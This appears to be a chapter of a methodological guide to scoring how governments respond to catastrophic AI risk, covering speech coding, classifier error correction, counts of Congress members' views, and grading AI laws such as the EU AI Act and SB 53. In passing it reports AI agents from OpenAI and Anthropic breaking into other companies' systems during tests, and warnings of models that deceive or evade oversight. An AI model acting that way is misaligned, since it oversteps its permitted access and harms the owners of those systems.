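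### Telling a reasoned rejection from neglect

An institution that considered a request and refused it may have the same response level as one that never looked at it. Three checks help tell them apart: whether the institution published its reasons, whether it addressed the evidence behind the warning, and whether it said what would change its mind.

California's Governor Gavin Newsom passes the first check. In 2024 he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most powerful AI models, writing that policy "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had urged a veto, saying there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reproduces both statements. Both address the evidence, if only to call it thin, and both imply that better evidence would be a reason to change course.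 But neither passage specifies how much evidence would be enough, so Newsom and the members of Congress can always ask for more.

The break-in at Hugging Face tests that position because it was an observed event in a real system, the kind of evidence the objectors had found missing, although it was far from mass casualties. Anyone who relied on the lack of evidence in 2024 should therefore have looked again in 2026, even if they reached the same answer. If they didn't look again, the scorer should stop recording their position as a reasoned rejection.

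Narayanan and Kapoor do better on the third check. They say they have tried to make predictions that could show whether AI is behaving like a normal technology, and they advise policymakers to be ready to change course if it isn't. They expect badly behaved systems to fail in low-stakes settings before anyone trusts them with more, but the agents in this same incident did their damage during testing. In their favor, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's immediate lesson from the incident was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity, which is an ordinary kind of failure.

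Chen reported that Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, put the chance of the world ending by 2030 at 0 percent and called the warnings irresponsible. A scorer should file this public answer as dismissal because it came with no evidence and it is hard to see what could change an estimate of 0 percent.

An institution's stated reason for not acting can be an excuse. It helps to check whether the reason came before the decision, and whether the institution demands the same standard of evidence for other dangers. A health ministry that stockpiles vaccines for a pandemic that has not happened cannot easily argue that it should wait for AI to cause harm before acting.

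None of this should raise the response level, which records only what an institution did. A separate field records the explanation: danger disputed, remedy disputed, dismissed, or no reason found. That field needs one more value, for institutions that cannot act. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published in May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan note that the US federal government had taken no concrete action even on transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers, which both camps support. Expert disagreement can't explain that inaction, which they blame on a system with too many veto points and too much procedure. A scorer can test their explanation by looking for failed attempts to act. Bills that died in committee or budget requests that Congress turned down would support it, and if there are none, neglect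 is more likely.

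## Measuring what policymakers say

A scorer can read everything one minister has said about AI, but not everything a whole parliament has said over several years. For that, researchers use text analysis to sort a large number of speeches or documents into categories and count them. The counts are evidence only for levels 1 and 2 of the response scale, acknowledgement and stated commitment, but they can show whether concern has spread beyond a few well-known legislators.

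The easiest figures to find measure attention rather than concern. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* counted 5 witnesses at congressional hearings on AI in 2017, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* counted 1,557 mentions of AI in the legislatures of 75 countries in 2023 and 1,889 in 2024. A minister's promise of cheaper electricity for data centres and a minister's warning of extinction would both add to the legislative total.

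### From documents to a count

Measuring concern takes five steps:

1. Choose the documents. Fix the source, the dates and the speakers before looking at any results. Hansard, the official record of the UK Parliament, covers awkward questions as well as prepared speeches, while a collection of press releases contains only what ministers wanted people to read.
2. Define the categories. Coding means assigning text to defined categories by written rules. A rule for "acknowledges catastrophic AI risk" might require the speaker to treat very large loss of life or lasting loss of control as a serious possibility, in their own voice.
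3. Have two people code the same sample of a few hundred passages without conferring.
4. Measure how far they agree. If they agree too little, rewrite the unclear rules and try again on a fresh sample.
5. Scale up with a machine, and test it on hand-coded passages that nobody used to build it.

Most of the difficulty in measuring what policymakers say lies in categorizing their statements. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) reported that Republicans were dismissing apocalyptic AI warnings as a money grab. Such remarks can use the same words as a warning, so coders need to record the speaker's stance as well as the topic.

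Coding passages is also safer than coding people. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analysed a series of US Senate hearings from 2023 and 2024. One of its examples of talk about AI's enormous benefits comes from Stuart Russell, who also signed the pause letter. He valued artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most mental tasks) at $14 quadrillion or more. The study also found that senators often repeated industry claims about future benefits without the witnesses' qualifications, which is a good reason to record hedges.

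The usual measure of agreement between coders is Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

Expected disagreement is how often two codes would differ if drawn at random from all the codes the two coders assigned. Alpha is 1 when the coders always agree and about 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance.

Suppose two people read the same 100 speeches and mark whether each one acknowledges catastrophic risk. Both say yes to 8, both say no to 86, and they split on 6, so they agree on 94 percent of the speeches. Much of that agreement could be chance, because only 22 of their 200 codes are "yes" and two codes picked at random would differ just 19.7 percent of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, is 1 − 0.06/0.197, or about 0.70. Klaus Krippendorff advised relying on data that reach 0.80 and drawing only tentative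 conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80, so these two coders need a clearer rule.

There are three common ways to scale up hand coding. A keyword search is fast and anyone can repeat it, but it misses statements that use none of the listed phrases, such as a speaker's description of machines that nobody can switch off. A classifier trained on hand-coded passages, often thousands of them, handles paraphrase better. A large language model can work directly from the written coding rules.

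*Concept Navigation and Classification via Open-Source Large Language Model Processing* (2025) used a language model to judge whether sentences from parliamentary speeches about AI promoted a particular view of it. Each prompt contained the debate's title, a single sentence and a definition of framing. Without the surrounding speech, a sentence that summarises an opponent's argument can look like the speaker's own view. *Two Centuries of Sexism in British Parliament* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to classify stance and sexism in Hansard, and includes a section on validating those judgements. Anyone measuring concern about AI also needs to validate the model's judgements, because the results make it possible to correct the count for the model's errors.

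### Correcting the count for errors

Two numbers describe a classifier's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that it flags, and specificity is the share of all other passages that it does not flag.

Suppose a classifier flags 60 of 1,000 speeches as acknowledging catastrophic risk, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97. The flagged speeches are a mixture of real cases and false alarms:

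flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.06 + 0.97 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) ≈ 0.039

The classifier flagged 60 speeches, but only about 39 acknowledge the risk. It found 31 of those and wrongly flagged 29 of the other 961. Nearly half the flags are false, even though the false-alarm rate is only 3 percent, because speeches that don't acknowledge the risk far outnumber those that do.

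The correction depends heavily on knowing the specificity precisely. If the coders tested the classifier on 200 speeches with no acknowledgement and it wrongly flagged 6, they would estimate specificity at 0.97, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.936 to 0.989. The true share of speeches with an acknowledgement could then be anywhere from zero to about 6 percent. Testing on 2,000 such speeches would narrow that range to roughly 3 to 5 percent. For a rare category, it is therefore worth hand-coding many speeches that have nothing to do with catastrophe.

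Classifier errors also distort trends. Suppose the flagged share doubles the following year, from 6 to 12 percent. If the classifier is as accurate as before, the true share has tripled, from 3.9 to 11.7 percent. If specificity has fallen to 0.91, the true share has barely changed, at 4.2 percent. Distinguishing these cases requires hand-coding a new sample from the second year.

### Statements from US and Chinese officials

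In an early attempt to document official concern, *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collected public statements about extreme AI risks from officials and experts in both countries. It did not compare these with a total number of statements, so it can't show how common such concern was. To find Chinese statements, Wasil and Durgin first searched for the usual Chinese term for AGI, then used the results to find more search terms, such as the Chinese for "existential risk" and "alignment". They concluded that leading technical figures and policymakers on both sides had acknowledged extreme risks. In one of the more striking Chinese texts, a 2024 document, a national standards committee told AI providers to be cautious with models able to deceive humans, replicate themselves or modify themselves.

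Wasil and Durgin state that they looked only for acknowledgements. Their collection therefore shows that policymakers made such statements, but it would omit dismissive speeches, however many there were.

It also mixes people who were giving warnings with people who were receiving them. Of the seven Chinese passages on safety and security, four came from academics and three from the standards committee, and two of those three were about illegal or politically forbidden content. The five American passages included Senate testimony from Dario Amodei and Yoshua Bengio, and three passages from members of Congress. One of the three was from Representative Don Beyer, who argued that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of the end of humanity was too high to ignore.

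### Two counts of Congress

Zephaniah Roe tried to score every sitting member of the US Congress, which avoids the selection problem. The study appeared on the forum LessWrong on 16 January 2026, according to the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026). Claude Sonnet 4.5 searched the web for each member's public statements on AI. GPT-4o then scored each member on how seriously they took AGI, how worried they were about a risk to all of humanity, and how much competition with China drove their views. On the China scale, 0 meant that the member didn't mention China or think it relevant, and 100 meant that competition with China was their only motive. The study cost about $300.

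Roe judged that roughly 20 members took AGI seriously, with no obvious partisan split. Claude found no substantial quotes from another 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. Most of the members with the greatest concern about existential risk were Democrats, and both parties talked a great deal about China.

Roe acknowledged that summarising beliefs is "inherently subjective and noisy", that politicians change their minds, and that an AI wrote much of the code. Roe checked many of the quotes and found at least one minor mistake. The scores looked reasonable on spot checks, but Roe still called them noisy.

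Spot checks do not yield a sensitivity or a specificity, so nobody can correct the figure of 20 for errors. Some of the evidence behind it is thin. Representative Eric Burlison, for example, is listed for saying that AI would probably be among the century's most consequential technological changes, which someone could say without believing in AGI. Members can also take AGI seriously without acknowledging a danger to humanity. According to Roe's notes, five of the listed members were concerned only about losing a race to China. The 151 should count as "no statement found", because a member who has said nothing may still be worried, and the search may have missed statements.

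The figures were out of date by the autumn. Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026) described the reaction on Capitol Hill the week Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* (2026) reported that dozens of lawmakers from both parties were promoting new proposals to regulate AI models.

A second count, *Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (Amram, 2026), followed on 19 November. It found that 42 senators and 120 House members in the incoming Congress, or 30 percent of the 535 seats, had made statements taking catastrophic risk seriously. Senator Chris Van Hollen made one of the strongest: "Frontier AI models pose risks for all of humanity today." Claude did the first round of grading. Amram then checked nearly every senator's grade, but was less thorough with the House.

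Roe's 20 and Amram's 162 don't belong on the same graph. Roe's 20 were members who took AGI seriously, while Amram's 162 took catastrophic risk seriously. A member can worry about AI-designed pathogens, for example, without having any view on AGI. An election also separates the two groups. Amram counted anyone who had made a suitable statement, and such a total tends to grow as the record gets longer, even if nobody becomes more worried.

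The September reaction makes a real increase very likely, but these two counts can't show how large it was. Roe released the code, so someone could apply the same rules to the statements available at each date. It would help if a sceptic did some of the checking, since both counts come from a forum where worry about AI is common.

### Who is behind a speech

Counts of parliamentary speeches partly measure how hard campaigners are working. On 29 January 2026, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath opened a House of Lords debate on an international moratorium on superintelligent AI and thanked the campaign group ControlAI for its support (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The opening speaker in a House of Commons debate on AI safety thanked two people from another campaign group, PauseAI, for helping with the preparation (Westminster Brief).

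These speeches are still acknowledgements, and persuading legislators to speak is a normal part of politics. But if the number of speeches doubles, it may be because one group hired more staff. A coder can record such thanks and report the count with and without those debates.

Quotation also inflates counts. On 8 January, Lord Fairfax of Cameron asked what the government was doing to keep advanced AI controllable. He repeated a warning from the head of MI5, the UK's domestic intelligence service, about autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). If ten peers quote the warning, it is still one warning from MI5, and a coder has to decide whether each peer endorses it.

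Ministers' replies should be counted separately because only ministers speak for the government. Their wording is often hard to classify. On 3 February a peer asked when superintelligence would arrive and how it would affect the country. Lord Leong replied for the government that some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030, with significant effects on the economy and national security (Parallel Parliament, 2026). One coder could read this as an acknowledgement of danger and another as a neutral summary of other people's views. Coders need written rules for such cases before they start counting.

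### When the key word changes its meaning

Until 2026, "superintelligence" was a useful search term, because officials who used it were often discussing whether anyone could control such powerful AI.

On 29 September President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or "SI", and the White House announced the change the same day in its *Fact Sheet* (2026). The order covers letters, websites, reports and policy documents but exempts old rules, contracts and grants. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the order defines SI as whatever US law already calls AI.

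The Trump administration's rebranding of AI as "super intelligence" raises keyword counts for superintelligence although nobody has expressed any concern. *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) traces the idea to July 2025, when Trump complained that the word "artificial" did no justice to the technology. Alarm had little to do with the change. The rebranding order cites "limitless opportunities", and the White House's *Lead the World in SI* calls the United States the "world leader in super intelligence" and highlights $2.7 trillion in technology investment.

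Suppose a department publishes 200 pages a month about AI, and 2 of them discuss the dangers of superintelligence. Before the order, a search for "superintelligence" finds about 2 pages. If the department complies fully, the same search finds all 200, of which 198 are false positives. A search for "artificial intelligence" has the opposite problem, because the department appears to have stopped writing about AI.

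Compliance with the rebrand has been patchy, which makes simple fixes harder. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that both terms appeared on the same State Department page, and that the term "AI" appeared in half of the 12 projects in an Energy Department announcement about Super Intelligence. California's governor told state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would use "SI" only for models at or near real superintelligence. If he is right, "SI" will refer to ordinary software in a department's press release but to something much more dangerous in a House speech.

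Spelling is only a partial guide. The industry normally uses one word, and the order uses two capitalized words. But the White House page also uses lower case, and the headline on Giella's article spells the president's term as one word. In a speech transcript, the transcriber chooses the spelling.

A better method is to search for every name for the technology at once and code the harm separately, because Trump's order did not rename extinction, loss of control or biological weapons. Coders should also hand-code new samples from after 22 September, when Trump announced the new name at the United Nations, and re-estimate the classifier's accuracy. Announcements unrelated to danger, such as those for the White House's Super Intelligence competition for schoolchildren, provide a useful check. If the new term becomes just as common in those announcements, its rise is a change of vocabulary.

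### Telling specific promises from cheap talk

An official can speak sincerely about AI risk and still promise nothing that anyone could check. Finance researchers have faced the same problem with companies' climate reports. In work that first circulated in 2022, Julia Bingler and colleagues built classifiers on ClimateBERT, a language model trained on climate texts, and used them to analyze reports from large companies in the MSCI World share index.

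The classifiers pick out the paragraphs about climate, then the ones that contain a commitment by the company, and then the ones whose commitments are specific. "We are committed to a sustainable future" is a commitment without specifics. A promise to cut a factory's emissions by 30 percent by 2030 is specific because it includes an amount, a place and a date. The cheap-talk index is the share of commitments that lack specifics, so a company with 20 commitments, 15 of them vague, scores 0.75.

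More cheap talk was correlated with faster growth in emissions and more negative news coverage, according to the summary in *Discourse vs emissions* (2025). Voluntary disclosure was often correlated with more cheap talk. *Fine-tuning ClimateBert transformer with ClimaText* (2023) quotes the finding that "targeted institutional investor engagement" was correlated with less cheap talk, as was reporting on financial dangers. These correlations don't prove that investor pressure made companies more precise, though that is a reasonable guess.

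A companion study by Bingler and colleagues looked at companies that had publicly backed the TCFD recommendations on climate reporting. According to *Detecting Greenwashing* (2025), announcing support did not lead companies to disclose more, and they said least about their strategy and targets. The closest parallel for AI is a government that signs a summit declaration and then publishes no plan.

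Specificity scores need care because the choice of text matters. *Measuring climate credibility?* (2026) compared companies' climate talk in presentations with their talk in answers to questions. The two measures were associated with different kinds of later bad news and differed in how they related to later changes in emissions. A minister's prepared speeches and answers in parliament may differ in the same way. Researchers would have to compare each with later budgets and laws before treating it as a predictor of action on AI.

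The test is easy to apply by hand to a few official statements about AI:

| Statement | Acknowledges catastrophic risk? | Commits to action? | Specific? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Hollen: AI models "pose risks for all of humanity today" | Yes | No | |
| Lord Leong: some experts expect AI to exceed human capabilities by 2030 | Unclear | No | |
| White House: the US is the "world leader in super intelligence" | No | No | |
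| Kanishka Narayan, UK AI minister: "We will legislate wherever necessary" | Not in this sentence | Yes | No |
| Labour's 2024 manifesto: "binding regulation" on the companies developing the most powerful models | Not in this passage | Yes | Yes |

Van Hollen's statement is the clearest acknowledgement of the five, but it scores zero on commitment. The manifesto pledge scores highest on specificity, but the business secretary still rejected such a law.

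## Grading laws and official commitments by their force

A law can bind companies in a way that a minister's pledge cannot, but few of the many AI provisions lawmakers have passed require the companies building AI to do anything. The number of AI laws is therefore a very poor measure of a government's response.

### Why counting laws misleads

The most careful count of American AI legislation comes from AGORA, the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive, a public database that researchers at Georgetown and Purdue universities launched in 2024. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* found 147 AI-related enactments by Congress between January 2020 and March 2025.

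But an entry in AGORA can be a whole law or a single section of one, and the 147 enactments come from about 24 laws. Five of these are the annual defence acts passed in the period, which set policy and authorise spending for the US military. They supplied 111 of the entries, or 76 percent, and the other 36 came from 19 laws. One entry ordered the Pentagon to design a pilot program for using AI in aerial refuelling. Another allowed grants for teaching AI, among other subjects, to high-school cadets.

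In the second part of the analysis, the Observatory found that most entries commission studies, assess impacts, support research and training, bring people together or call for more policy documents. Very few place concrete requirements on AI systems. Provisions that reward compliance or punish refusal were so rare that the analysts left them out.

AGORA's tags are too broad to show how many of the 147 address the dangers in the warnings. The "safety" tag covers a relevant review of defences against AI-enabled biological attacks, but also work on keeping military systems running without GPS. The evidence that Congress imposed few binding requirements is good, but finding the share of entries that address catastrophic risk would require someone to read them again with a narrower rule.

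AGORA's coders leave out laws that mention AI only in passing, and two people read every entry. In *Introducing the AI Governance and Regulatory Archive (AGORA)*, Arnold, Schiff and colleagues tested the coding by giving 21 documents to two separate pairs of coders. Agreement averaged 0.83 on Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance as Krippendorff's alpha does. It was as low as 0.43 for some tags, so it is worth checking a single tag before relying on it.

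The defence act that President Trump signed in December 2025 has 37 AI-related sections, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory. Including them would raise the earlier count by a quarter.

### Five questions about any measure

Climate researchers had the same trouble with counting policies. In 2015 André Schaffrin, Sebastian Sewerin and Sibylle Seubert published an index of climate policy activity that weights each policy by its strength, so a country with three strong policies can outrank one with ten weak ones. They graded each policy on six things: how ambitious its objectives are, how many emitters or technologies it covers, whether it is part of a wider plan, how large its budget is, how firmly it provides for implementation, and whether anyone monitors the results.

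For AI, five questions cover most of the same points, each graded from 0 to 2. The cutoffs between grades are proposals, like those for the response level.

1. Whom does it cover? 0 if companies choose whether to take part, 1 if it misses some leading developers, 2 if it reaches all of them that do business in the territory.
2. What must they do? 0 for nothing specific, 1 for publishing plans, reporting or arranging checks, 2 for reducing the danger itself.
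3. Who checks? 0 for the company alone, 1 for outsiders who depend on what the company shows them, 2 for outsiders with a legal right to look inside.
4. What happens to a company that refuses? 0 for nothing, 1 for a fine with a fixed ceiling, 2 for a fine that grows with the company or an order to withdraw the model.
5. When does it start? 0 if there is no date or the date is still to come, 1 if the duty applies but nobody can enforce it yet, 2 if somebody can.

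Integration matters less when grading single measures, so it drops out. The enforcer's budget needs its own search, because laws seldom settle it.

The table gives the grades in brackets, as of 6 December 2026. The last column is the response level that the measure supports.

| Measure | Whom it covers | What they must do | Who checks | Penalty | Start | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Every provider on the EU market, with extra duties for the most powerful models (2) | Assess and reduce systemic risks, test models, report serious incidents (2) | The European Commission, which can demand documents and evaluate models (2) | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; the Commission can also restrict or recall a model (2) | Duties from August 2025, Commission's powers from August 2026 (2) | 4 |
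| California's SB 53 | Developers above a computing threshold; the main duties apply above $500 million in revenue (2) | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers (1) | The state's Office of Emergency Services receives reports; the attorney general can sue (1) | Up to $1 million per violation (1) | January 2026 (2) | 4 |
| New York's RAISE Act, as enacted | Much the same companies (2) | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report incidents within 72 hours (1) | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; the attorney general can sue (1) | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations (1) | January 2027 (0) | 4 |
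| White House accord, September 2026 | Six companies that chose to sign (0) | Run internal controls and a safety team, hire an auditor, hold board reviews (1) | Auditors whom the company hires, and its own board (1) | None (0) | No dates (0) | 1 |
| SI Force deadline for hiring auditors | The same six companies (0) | Hire an external auditor (1) | A committee of the company's own board (0) | None (0) | 31 December 2026 (0) | 2 |

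Adding up the grades would be a mistake, because a law with enormous fines and unlimited inspections would get 8 out of 10 even if it covered no leading developer. The SI Force deadline also has a lower total than the accord, although it made the accord stricter.

The three laws differ most in their penalties. A company with $20 billion in annual revenue could be fined at most $1 million for each violation of SB 53, or 0.005 percent of that revenue. Under the EU's rules, the same company could be fined $600 million. SB 53 may still work, since executives also care about lawsuits and bad publicity, but the fine alone gives a large developer little reason to change a release date.

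The EU AI Act's requirements for general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year, so the grade for that year was 1. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The widely reported push to postpone the Act mainly concerned its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, and the Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on time.

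New York's RAISE Act shows why a scorer should grade the enacted text. The version legislators passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it that December. The final law dropped the prohibition, cut the maximum fines by 90% and came much closer to California's law. A scorer who graded the June version and never updated the grade would still have New York at 2 for what companies must do.

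The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It already supports level 4 because it will bind companies without any further decision by officials. The record should include the effective date because legislators could postpone it.

### What a deadline adds to a voluntary promise

The September accord is voluntary, as were AI companies' 2023 safety commitments to the White House. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, noted that the accord's four commitments came without dates. A company that had not hired an auditor by 2030 could still say it planned to. The accord therefore scores only 1, for the same reason as the UK government's promise to "explore" new rules.

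The dates came on 3 December, when the six signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) met the administration's Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force, which adopted its charter in October according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). By 31 December each company should have a team monitoring model safety, an external auditor and a published timetable for technical controls. By 31 January it should have minimum internal standards, and it will "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

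On 1 January, anyone can ask six companies to name their auditors. This raises the score to 2, and the companies get the credit because they made the promise.

The commitment does not earn a higher grade. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, pointed out that missing the date carries no penalty, and Stan pointed out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet its deadline by signing a contract with an auditor on December 31, before the audit has begun. Officials and companies have also not fully defined the "critical areas" that the new controls should monitor, according to a report on the Chinese news site ifeng.

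A coalition of advocacy groups had made a similar complaint two weeks before the accord. In a letter of 16 September to Senate leaders, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), they argued that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They asked for binding government safety standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further.

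### Bills before Congress

By December three bills went some way towards those requests. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compared them for the newsletter Transformer. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in what companies would have to do and who would check:

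- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, is the least prescriptive. Independent organisations would examine the models, but there would be no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would create a licensing system. Independent organisations would do the checking, and a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would place government evaluators inside the companies, to test models against government standards before the companies used them even internally. Developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. CAISI, the small US government centre that tests AI models, could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities.

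The coalition's first request was for binding standards, which the FRONTIER Act would not provide even if Congress passed it. The SAFE AI Act would meet all three requests on paper. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), its sponsors promised civil penalties and emergency powers and called the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. But apart from the emergency powers, most of the act would take effect 18 months after enactment, and Hashim and colleagues regard this delay as its biggest problem. If it became law this month, most of its duties would begin in June 2028.

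None of these bills counts above level 2, a stated commitment, because a bill obliges nobody. Even that level describes the sponsors better than it describes Congress, since three representatives cannot commit the other 532 members. For Congress as a whole, a scorer should list the bills as pending, with the stage each has reached and the grades it would earn if it passed unchanged.

The stages matter because most bills never pass. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, according to its sponsors' release of 2 December (Targeted News Service), and Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act the next day. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Three more in the Senate had no timetable for a vote (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on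 Wednesday*). Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 dies, and its sponsors must reintroduce it.

Bills also change while keeping their names, so a grade for one means little without the date of the text. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that in June, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte circulated a draft framework that would have overridden state laws for three years. The FRONTIER Act that Obernolte introduced in July still aimed for uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan's later revision leaves stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

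A new federal law could weaken the overall response. If Congress had replaced the state laws with lighter duties, a count of laws would have gone up while companies' obligations went down. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, made a related objection to a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers, arguing that the bill would make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it already was. The scorer therefore has to grade what a law would remove as well as what it would add.

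Grading texts also misses informal pressure. Hashim and colleagues remark that the MONITOR Act's licensing would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. If officials can already delay a release by making their wishes known, that pressure has some force, but it leaves no text to grade, and outsiders have no obvious way to tell when it stops.

### Recording reversals

On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. One part directed the Commerce Department to require developers of the most powerful models to report their training runs and safety test results. This requirement relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president demand information from industry. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

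A record that shows only today's position would omit the order altogether. One that shows only the highest score ever reached would suggest that the duty still exists. The scorer should keep a dated entry for each change, here for the request that governments monitor the development of advanced systems:

| Date | Event | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Biden gives the Commerce Department the task and the authority | 3 |
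| January 2024 | The White House announces that the department has used the Defense Production Act to compel reports | 4 |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes the order | 0 or 1 |

The last score depends on whether a search of the new administration's statements finds any acknowledgement of the danger, since Biden's statements no longer count. The binding requirement lasted about a year. In September 2024 the department proposed a regulation to make the reports regular, but never finalized it.

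It probably mattered that the regulation was unfinished. Nearly three months before the AI order, Biden signed an order on American investment in sensitive Chinese technologies, including AI. The Treasury wrote detailed regulations under it, which survived the change of president, and in December 2025 Congress gave them a firm basis in statute (Kraus, 2026, *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*). The investment rules had a different purpose and more political support, so the comparison is not a clean test. Still, a president can revoke an order with a signature, whereas repealing a finished regulation requires a formal procedure and repealing a statute requires an act of Congress.

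Each entry should therefore record who could undo the measure, how they could do it, and what remained if they did. The government's testing institute continued under a new name after Biden's order ended, so lowering every score linked to the order would have gone too far.

### Laws in force and laws in use

Section 1535 of the latest defence act is closer to the experts' warnings than most of what AGORA counts. It required the Pentagon to set up, by 1 April 2026, a committee of senior officials to plan for artificial general intelligence and its risks. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, found no public sign by 30 June that the committee existed. The Pentagon does not have to announce it, so the lack of an announcement doesn't prove neglect. But Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own and required only quarterly meetings and a report by 31 January 2027.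 The right entry for the committee is "unknown" until that report is due.

Officials can also carry out a law in a way its drafters did not intend. The same act orders the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems for security and ethical compliance, among other things. Kraus compared this requirement with the department's AI strategy, which states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Officials who believe that may write an assessment that satisfies the statute but changes very little.

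SB 53 has been in force since January. In November the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify* (2026), a guide to implementing it. The guide treats some basic questions as still open for California to decide: which companies the rules should cover, how detailed their safety frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. The writing group included people who have since joined the state's Office of Emergency Services and Anthropic, so it was well informed but not detached. The group describes the law as a way to produce evidence about AI risks by trusting companies to design their own safeguards and empowering officials to verify their claims. A scorer measuring whether the law is used should therefore check whether officials have tested any company's claims, rather than count the frameworks online.

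The European Commission has begun to use its powers. In October its AI Office was looking into how OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had broken into other companies' systems during tests (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). By 6 December the Commission was "currently assessing" the two AI companies' replies, and formal investigations could open that month (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

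It helps to record enforcement in steps:

1. The enforcer asks questions.
2. It opens a formal investigation.
3. It publishes a finding.
4. It orders a change or imposes a fine, and the company complies.

The Commission had reached the first step and planned the second, so the AI Act stays at level 4. Opening the investigations would not raise it to level 5, which requires that the enforcer act on breaches and that outsiders can confirm companies comply. A fine would show enforcement most clearly, but closing a case with published reasons would also show that the enforcer had checked. If there were no cases, outsiders could not tell whether every company was complying or nobody was checking.

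The companies may also have a defence, because the Act exempts some research and testing done before a model reaches the market. Lawyers disagree about whether the exemption covers these break-ins. If it does, the Act does not apply to the kind of incident that alarmed people in the summer of 2026, and its grade for coverage should fall from 2 to 1.

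## Tracking government budgets and agency capacity

Governments need paid staff to check whether companies obey a law. Budgets are good evidence of what a government takes seriously, because money that goes to one agency can't go to another. But a budget figure can be the amount requested, the maximum authorized, the amount appropriated or the amount spent, and the published figures for one small agency in a single year can differ tenfold.

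### The five stages of public money

In the United States, public money goes through five stages:

1. Request: the president asks Congress for an amount.
2. Authorisation: Congress passes a law that sets up a programme or continues it, often with a maximum budget. This provides no money.
3. Appropriation: Congress votes the agency money for a given fiscal year, which starts on 1 October.
4. Obligation: the agency commits the money by hiring someone or signing a contract.
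5. Spending: the government pays.

A budget request reaches level 2 on the response scale because it names an amount that anyone can check later. An authorisation is also level 2, unless it gives the agency a new legal power. An appropriation reaches level 3. Obligations and spending don't raise the level, but they show whether anyone received the money.

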